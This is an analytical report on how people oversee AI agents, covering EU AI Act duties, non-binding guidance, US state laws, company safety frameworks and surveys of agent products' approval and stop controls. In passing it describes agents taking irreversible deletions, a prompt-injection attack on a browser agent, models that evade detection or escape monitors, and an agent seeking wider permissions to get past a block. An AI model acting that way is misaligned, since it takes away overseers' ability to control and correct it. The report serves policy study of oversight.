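These duties match fairly well the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Understanding and interpreting the system gives overseers knowledge, being able to override and stop it gives them power, and awareness of automation bias is a small part of self-control. But the article does not mention time. The five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so developers have a lot of room to decide how much is enough.

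The exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a mistaken match can do great harm in those fields.

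### The deployer's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The word "support" is the closest either article comes to requiring that these people have enough time. For example, a recruiter with ten minutes to check 400 applications may have the training and authority but hardly has the necessary support.

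Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, which would include the 400 applicants.

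*Regulating AI Agents* points to a gap between the two articles. Developers must design oversight measures and tell deployers about them, but deployers' duty to follow instructions does not clearly oblige them to set up complex oversight arrangements, and their duty to monitor is passive. If that is correct, a developer could specify that a person should review every rejection, and the deployer might not have to assign anyone to do it.

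The text supports this reading only in part. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", so deployers seem to be expected to implement those measures. A deployer that ignored an explicit instruction to review each rejection would have trouble showing that it had used the system as instructed. The gap is more serious where the instructions are vague, for example if they recommend "appropriate human review" without defining it.

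### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The oversight duties therefore depend on whether a particular agent is high-risk, and there are two ways it can be:

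1. The agent is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body.
2. The developer intends the agent for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice.

Whether an agent is high-risk under the Act depends on what it is used for, not on how powerful its underlying model is. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may involve few duties under the Act, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. The summarising agent could become high-risk if a company connects it to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

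Some agents used in the Annex III areas are exempt because they do not pose a significant risk. The law firm Slaughter and May lists four grounds: the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. An agent that sorts applications into folders by job title might qualify. However, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk job into harmless-looking steps, because linked actions are assessed together if they serve a high-risk purpose.

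A company cannot avoid them by involving a person either. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that under the same draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The hiring agent would remain high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection.

A general coding or office agent usually falls outside both categories because writing software and managing files are not listed uses. The furniture shop, for example, would have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee its agent. Some of the agent's actions are irreversible, but the Act classifies systems by their purpose, not by what they have permission to do.

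This could change if the draft guidelines become final. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, classify a system that its developer presents as broadly useful as high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems. It adds that many developers openly market their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

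Some developers could design their office agents to meet Article 14, which would extend human oversight to much everyday work. Others could remove recruitment from their sales material and forbid it in every document, which would cost less and leave the agent unchanged. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. If the furniture shop used its general office agent to rank job applicants, the shop would be changing the agent's intended purpose and could become the "provider" of a high-risk system. A small shop would struggle to redesign an agent for human oversight. Since the 2026 amendments, the original developer has had to supply documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. But the developer is exempt if it clearly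 specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

Agents that are not high-risk, such as an ordinary office agent, still come under some rules, but none of these rules puts a person in charge of the agent's actions. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation by any AI system, and since August 2026 it has required transparency from agents that interact with people or generate content. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also manage "systemic" risks. The code of practice for these developers includes loss of control among the risks they must assess, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds that it contains little about how to control an agent and nothing specific on oversight procedures or emergency stops at the level of the model.

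### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it gives two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as the hiring agent | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
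| Systems in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's lawmakers gave two main reasons. The technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. For now, developers have no official standard for what "effectively overseen" means for an agent.

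A high-risk system already on the market on the new date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. A company that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting Article 14, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This may matter less for agents than for other software if replacing the underlying model, which developers often do, counts as a significant change.

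The amending regulation also weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. For most office agents, the earlier duty was the closest the Act came to requiring training for the person in charge.

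### Guidance written for agents

Officials elsewhere have written about agents more directly, but mostly in non-binding documents. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST also has a general *AI Risk Management Framework* from 2023. In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

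| Document | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | Which actions need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Acting on a remote biometric match, with exceptions |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No | Organisations that deploy agents | High-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and whatever the user chooses |
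| NIST's risk framework | No | Any organisation that adopts it | None listed; the organisation decides |
| Paris Call | No | The countries and companies that signed | None listed |

Singapore's framework comes closest to the approval rule for listed actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data and making payments. If the furniture shop followed it, the deletion and the card erasure would need a person's approval and, on a sensible reading, the customer email would too. The bad merge at call 31 would still go through because it looks routine and the shop can undo it. The framework also recommends that organisations train overseers and audit whether their oversight works, because they are prone to automation bias and fatigue. Article 14 requires only that overseers remain aware of automation bias.

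In its risk framework, NIST asks organisations to define and document how people will oversee their AI systems, and to have a way to disengage or deactivate a system that is not behaving as intended. A company could do this with one stop button or by having a person approve every payment. NIST's newer initiative on agents supports technical standards and research, including on security and how to establish an agent's identity. Reliable identification would help with oversight because nobody can withdraw an agent's passwords without knowing which agent is using them. It would not determine when a person has to step in.

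Signatories of the Paris Call include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promise outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, because a company that learns how another company's agent evaded supervision can check its own agents. But a signatory could keep both promises without having anyone monitor its agents.

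### State laws in the United States

The US state laws that most clearly require human involvement apply to particular decisions and professions, whether or not the AI is an agent. California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to process claims, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may approve treatment automatically, because the rule covers only decisions that can hurt the patient.

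Illinois has had a similar rule for psychotherapy since August 2025. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Both laws specify which action requires a human and what qualifications that person must have, which makes them easier to enforce than a general duty of oversight. However, a physician's signature on a denial does not prove that the physician studied the case.

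California's privacy regulator has tried to address that problem in its rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Businesses must comply with these rules from January 2027. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. This is close to a legal definition of meaningful supervision, although it also lacks a requirement about time.

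Under California's definition, a system is not making the decision if a qualified person is really involved, so the duties to notify people and let them opt out do not apply. This gives employers a reason to put a competent recruiter in charge, but also a reason to exaggerate what the recruiter does. In the EU, a recruiter's involvement would not change the AI hiring agent's status.

Another Californian law, Assembly Bill 316, applies to ordinary agents as well. Since January 2026, companies sued for harm have been unable to argue in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law would not require the furniture shop to supervise its agent, but the shop could not blame the agent for deleting 90 customers.

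### Utah's staged rule for prescriptions

Most of these rules set one level of oversight and keep it there. Utah is testing a rule that relaxes with experience. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician's role changes as the number of patients grows:

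| Stage | What the physician does | What this can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued | Any wrong prescription that the physician recognises | Errors the physician misses, including those due to a patient's incomplete answers |
| Patients 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Further use of a wrong treatment, and repeats of the same error | Harm from the first few uses |
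| After patient 500 | Checks a weekly sample | A recurring fault, once it turns up in a sample | Most one-off errors |

In the terms used for agents, the physician is in the loop for the first stage and a reviewer after that. The short list of treatments makes this easier to justify. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin, so discovering the problem a few days late usually does limited damage. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can cause serious harm with the first dose.

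The main weakness is that 100 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that the mistake never occurs among the first 100 patients and an 8% chance that it never occurs among the first 500. The second stage comes too late to help the patient concerned, but it is still valuable because it gives the physician four times as many cases in which to find a fault.

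The size of the sample limits how much the last stage can detect. If the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20 of them at random, a single wrong prescription has a 10% chance of being checked. If the AI makes the same mistake five times a week, the chance that the physician checks at least one case is about 41% in the first week and 88% within four weeks, by which time 20 patients have received the wrong treatment. The physician must also recognise the mistake.

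The schedule sets its stages by number of patients, which is not in itself evidence of safety. It would be safer to loosen oversight only if the error rate in the previous stage was low enough, and to go back a stage whenever the company changes the underlying model. With those two additions, a business could use a similar schedule for its own agents. For example, the furniture shop could approve the first 100 batches of deletions, then hold each later batch for thirty days while someone reviews a sample.

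### Why stop buttons and rollbacks may fail

Article 14 relies heavily on the overseer's ability to stop a system and reverse its output. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that both tools depend on assumptions that often do not hold for agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone has to foresee and specify those events, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but after an irreversible action there may be no such state. Article 14's duties also assume that people can follow an agent's actions as they happen, which is doubtful when agents work at superhuman speed or interact with one another.

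The argument about unforeseen events is strongest against automatic switches, because a person with a stop button can respond to something nobody predicted. That is a good reason to have a person there, but they have to notice the problem in time, and the shop's supervisor would have less than a minute.

The argument about rollbacks is harder to answer. When the shop's supervisor presses stop after call 95, the agent halts, but 90 customers are already missing from the database. The agent is in a safe state in the sense that it is doing no more damage, but the shop's records are not. Article 14 refers to the state of the system, but for an agent, the state of everything it has changed matters more.

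The article may be flexible enough to deal with this, because it requires *effective* oversight and measures that match a system's autonomy. A regulator could conclude that an agent which acts faster than people can react needs approval before irreversible actions, or a delay before they take effect. The shop's thirty-day hold on deletions is such a delay, and it creates a safe state that did not exist before.

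Developers may also lack the information they need to design such measures. A company that builds a hiring agent on another company's model must explain the agent's limitations to recruiters and help them detect failures. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough for this. Oversight is also costly, so companies have little reason to read the article strictly. Until a standard or a court settles what the article requires, a developer can argue that a stop button is enough.

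## What AI companies promise and what their products allow

The EU's oversight duties are not binding before December 2027, so AI companies still largely decide for themselves how closely people supervise agents. They describe their decisions in product documentation and in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the risks a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply. The leading companies' frameworks concern disasters, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's contains a general rule that a person must approve an agent's actions. Whether a user can approve, watch or stop an agent depends on the product, and at the end of 2025 some well-known products offered very little control.

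OpenAI had addressed everyday supervision more directly in 2023. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested seven practices, including requiring a person's approval for some actions, monitoring agents automatically and making sure someone can always turn an agent off. These were suggestions for the whole industry and did not commit OpenAI to anything. OpenAI made its formal commitments in its safety framework, which depends mainly on how capable a model is.

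### Which harms the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The furniture shop's 90 deleted customers fall far below both thresholds, as would an agent wiping a large company's records or paying a million-dollar fake invoice.

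OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. Its bar is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It also has a category for loss of control, which covers the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. An agent's theft from a single customer would fit that description but would probably not be serious enough to count.

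It makes sense for a company to reserve its most expensive tests for the worst outcomes, since nobody can correct those afterwards. Anthropic also says it covers other risks in other documents, such as its usage policy. But a customer who knows that a company has a safety framework still knows almost nothing about whether the company's agent will ask before it deletes a file.

### What triggers a safeguard

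OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Anthropic has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two are more directly relevant to agents.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | A model that greatly increases an existing danger, for example by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Have sufficient safeguards before deployment |
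| OpenAI: Critical | A model that creates a new kind of danger, for example by planning and executing novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A system that people rely on heavily, with extensive access and some capacity for autonomy and deception, that could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a global catastrophe more likely | Publish an account of the system's behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk |
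| Anthropic: automated research | AI that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Log all critical AI development work, have AI check the logs, and submit its risk report to an outside reviewer |

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". This threshold concerns what the model can do, and OpenAI tests for it before deployment. A customer who lets a less capable agent run all night with the company's passwords does not cross any of OpenAI's thresholds.

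Under OpenAI's framework, the ability to work alone for a long time does not trigger a safeguard by itself either. OpenAI calls this ability "long-range autonomy" when a model can carry out enough steps to cause severe harm without human direction. The framework's first version included it in a tracked category called "Model Autonomy". In April 2025 OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category of its own and moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research, because it thought too little was yet known about how autonomy could cause severe harm. If a model reaches High in a tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

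OpenAI's newer framework comes closer to treating autonomy as a danger in its own right. It defines three tiers for loss of control. A first-tier model reliably completes complex tasks but is well below expert level, and it deceives people only in narrow situations set up to elicit deception. A second-tier model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection. A third-tier model outperforms the best experts, works autonomously for long periods, and may escape human control without its monitors noticing. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. It lists example behaviours for each tier but no safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell what would change when a model moved up a tier, except that OpenAI would not deploy it if the remaining risk were unacceptable.

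Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on both what a system can do and how people use it. This is better than a test of capability alone, which would leave out an agent's permissions. However, Anthropic does not say how much reliance counts as "highly relied on" or how much access counts as "extensive", so only Anthropic can tell when a system has crossed the threshold. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to agents that work inside AI companies and could tamper with the training of their successors, and perhaps later to agents in government.

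The threshold for automated research is more precise. Part of it is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, the threshold would be an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9). Under a revision in July 2026, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross this part of the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. Agents could therefore do much of Anthropic's research without crossing it.

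Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and its rules for these reports contain its most direct reference to unsupervised agents. A report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" on the date the report describes. This helps outsiders, who would otherwise have little chance of learning about such work. Anthropic must describe the work and its risks, but this rule does not require a person to supervise it.

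Google DeepMind has updated its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of its models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable.

### Where a person comes in

OpenAI does mention human approval of agents' actions, in an appendix of possible safeguards. The appendix lists five arguments that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

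1. The model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself.
2. It consistently acts on human values, even in unfamiliar situations.
3. It follows its instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm.
4. People and other AI systems detect and prevent harmful actions.
5. It lacks the access it would need.

OpenAI may rely on one argument or several, provided that together they cover every plausible way the harm could happen. Human approval falls under the fourth argument. A system could require approval for an agent's actions by default, or only when a monitoring model raises an alarm. OpenAI could instead rely on other measures, such as limiting the agent's access, without requiring human approval.

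The appendix also suggests how to check that such alarms work. Either the system blocks the action outright, or studies show that users with the relevant expertise "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". Such studies come very close to testing for meaningful supervision, and a company could run them on the permission prompts in its ordinary products. But OpenAI presents them only as an illustration for models at the High threshold, and warns readers not to treat the list as a checklist.

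OpenAI's more recent statements put little emphasis on approval. In November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk* summarised OpenAI's approach as a combination of model alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. All four can operate without a person approving individual actions. Anthropic's similar recommendations for the industry include monitoring AI systems, restricting what they can do and reviewing code, but no rule about who must approve an agent's actions.

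In September 2026 Microsoft, by contrast, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the code requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the furniture shop's database refused a deletion, an agent that followed the code would report that it could not finish the job instead of looking for another account with wider permissions.

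These rules would apply to everyday tasks as well as to disasters, so they are more relevant to most users than a threshold for cyberweapons. But the safety of a model that accepts shutdown depends on the person who decides when to shut it down, and the rules would help little if nobody were watching the model. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, but it planned to revise the draft and use the new version in development from 2027.

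### Who decides

A framework also needs someone who can refuse to release a model. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board may reverse the decision. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the advisers have the knowledge to oversee a release but lack the causal power to stop it.

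At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, or if the trust requests a review. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were good. Still, Anthropic's reviewers may publish criticism of it, and at least 200 employees see each full report, so a bad decision would be hard to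 hide from everyone.

The Future of Life Institute says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. All three companies therefore seem to leave the final decision, at least initially, to people who also have to keep the business competitive.

### Weaker promises to pause

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that safety frameworks share a promise to halt development if safeguards are not ready in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

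Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because a company that pauses by itself may make the world less safe. It argues that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

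The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

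Neither commitment applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely case, and it is also the one in which keeping a promise to pause would hurt a company most. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but nobody can enforce that statement of intent.

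The argument that a company shouldn't pause alone is reasonable if competitors would quickly take its place. But every leading company can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them pauses. The argument also gives each company an incentive to believe that its competitors are less careful than it is.

OpenAI loosened its promise in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously committed not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but its new framework allowed it to release even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

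OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. This was partly a response to a security incident involving its own agents. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met stricter security requirements, while much of the rest remained paused.

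On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. The threshold clearly had some effect, because OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors. But the company was still defining the stricter requirements during those weeks, and it decided for itself when work met them.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a major run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn this into a rule.

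### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration, has experts grade AI companies' safety practices about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. They used public documents and a company survey, organised under 37 indicators in six areas. Each company's overall grade is the average of the reviewers' scores. The two areas most relevant here are safety frameworks and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

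| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when their models approached danger thresholds. They said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Changes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own texts support the finding that promises were weakened or dropped. The institute also criticised the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

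The grades are less reliable than the finding about pauses. Each reviewer decided how to weight each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Small differences can also change a letter grade. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The Future of Life Institute has also long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and the panel includes several researchers and campaigners who share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. The institute openly aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Alibaba, xAI,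 DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and their grades partly reflect this.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, since its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for product controls, which customers often have to configure, but it does not explain why Mistral has no full safety framework. Mistral could publish one whether or not its models are open.

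The index is not designed to show how well people supervise agents in ordinary use. One of its 37 indicators concerns companies' internal monitoring and control, but none covers whether a customer can approve an agent's action or stop the agent halfway through a task. A company could therefore improve its grade considerably without changing any of the permission prompts in its products.

### What 30 agents let their users do

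The 2025 AI Agent Index is a better source on products. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls in a row on its own, change things in its environment, and handle a range of tasks without special setup. It also needed many users or an important developer. The sample has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. It leaves out tools that only write code, but includes Claude Code because people can use it for other work.

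Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, such as whether it asks for approval and how a user can stop it, and a colleague checked each entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The results describe products as of 31 December 2025.

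| Power | What the researchers found among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Approving | Three command-line agents ask before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands; four agents that browse the web ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying |
| Watching | Five have a "watch mode" for critical actions; ten show detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six show only summaries of their reasoning |
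| Stopping | Twenty document a way to pause or stop; four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them |

Browser agents gave users the least control during a task. Staufer and colleagues placed them at levels 4 and 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. After sending a request to Perplexity's Comet or an agent from Browser Use, a user cannot easily step in until the agent finishes. This is a serious limitation because browser agents read pages written by strangers. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious page could make Comet carry out commands its user had never given. A user who notices this happening needs to be able to interrupt the agent immediately.

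Agents that use the web do not have to be this autonomous. ChatGPT Agent also operates a browser, but it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. The difference supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is a design decision.

On the business platforms, people have most of their control before the agent starts. An employee chooses the events that trigger the agent, the actions it may take and any limits on those actions. After that, a new email or a database change can start the agent at any hour. Six platforms let agents complete tasks this way without any human involvement: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

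Six may be an undercount, because Staufer and colleagues leave out HubSpot Breeze, which they describe elsewhere as reaching level 5 when events trigger it automatically. Breeze requires approval by default, but an agent triggered in the background can run without approval, so the default may protect people mainly when someone is already at the computer.

The four agents with no documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Watsonx and n8n are also among the six platforms where agents can run without a person. Someone who runs n8n on their own server could presumably shut down the server to stop a faulty task, but that would stop everything else running on it too. Some other platforms offer only a switch that stops every agent or withdraws the whole deployment. A manager who suspects that one agent is making mistakes may hesitate to use such a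 switch if it would also halt customer service.

Safety documents were less common than controls. The researchers found a reference to a safety framework for 15 of the 30 agents and no framework for ten. They included general policies such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, so 15 is an upper estimate of how many agents came with commitments as detailed as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They list Z.ai as the only Chinese developer in the sample with a published safety or trust framework, but the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Z.ai had no published safety framework. The two projects may have used different definitions.

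Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are developers' reports on a system's tests and safeguards. (Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini system in one of their case studies.) Most other developers relied on reports about the underlying model or published nothing. Tests of a model alone can miss dangers that come from its tools, memory and permissions. For example, a model that answers questions about databases perfectly may still delete the wrong records when a shop gives it access to a real database.

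The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found documented testing by outsiders for only three agents. Across all safety topics, 56% of the entries were blank for lack of public information, compared with 17% for the index as a whole. Business platforms (66%) and browser agents (60%), the two kinds of product most likely to run without a person, had more gaps than chat products (44%).

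### When several companies share one agent

Almost all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but many of the companies that sell the agents did not develop those models. HubSpot Breeze, for example, uses only OpenAI's models. OpenAI tests the models for dangerous capabilities. HubSpot builds the approval settings but cannot foresee every use. The customer decides which events trigger the agent and which actions need approval, but cannot inspect how the models work.

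OpenAI could therefore keep every promise in its framework while a customer's agent sent thousands of wrong invoices with nobody watching. Microsoft's draft code has a similar limit, because it covers Microsoft's own models and Copilot Studio relied on other companies' models at the end of 2025. A company buying an agent would learn more from asking whether the agent's individual tasks can be stopped than from reading the model developer's safety framework.

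A model developer could also require companies that build on its models to offer a working stop control, just as its usage policy already restricts what they may do. That would place the duty on the company that designs the controls and reach many products at once, because few model families are involved. The developer would still need a way to check that the control worked.

### What public documents cannot show

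Staufer and colleagues' method can show that a company describes a stop button, but not how quickly the button works or what happens to a half-finished task. If the furniture shop's agent finished its current batch of deletions before stopping, the documents would still count as describing a stop control. So at most 20 agents have a documented control that would help in an emergency.

A company may also have safeguards that it does not publish, perhaps to hide its defences from attackers or because it shares the details only with paying customers. The researchers marked an entry "None found" when they had no information and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. They read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed material in other languages. The four agents with no documented stop option may therefore still have one.

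Documents are also a poor guide to what users do with the controls they have, such as whether they turn on auto-approve.

The record is also already out of date. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the index's cutoff, and OpenAI says it will revise its own. An agent that cited Anthropic's framework in December 2025 could still count among the 15 by citing it today, even though the company no longer promises to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's July revision and OpenAI's August slowdown.

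Direct tests would settle some of these questions at modest cost. A tester could give each of the 30 agents the same harmless task in a copy of a real system, press stop halfway through, and count how many more actions it took. The tester could also include a risky step, such as a permanent deletion, and see whether the agent asked first. These tests would reveal any safeguards that companies had not published and any stop buttons that did not work.

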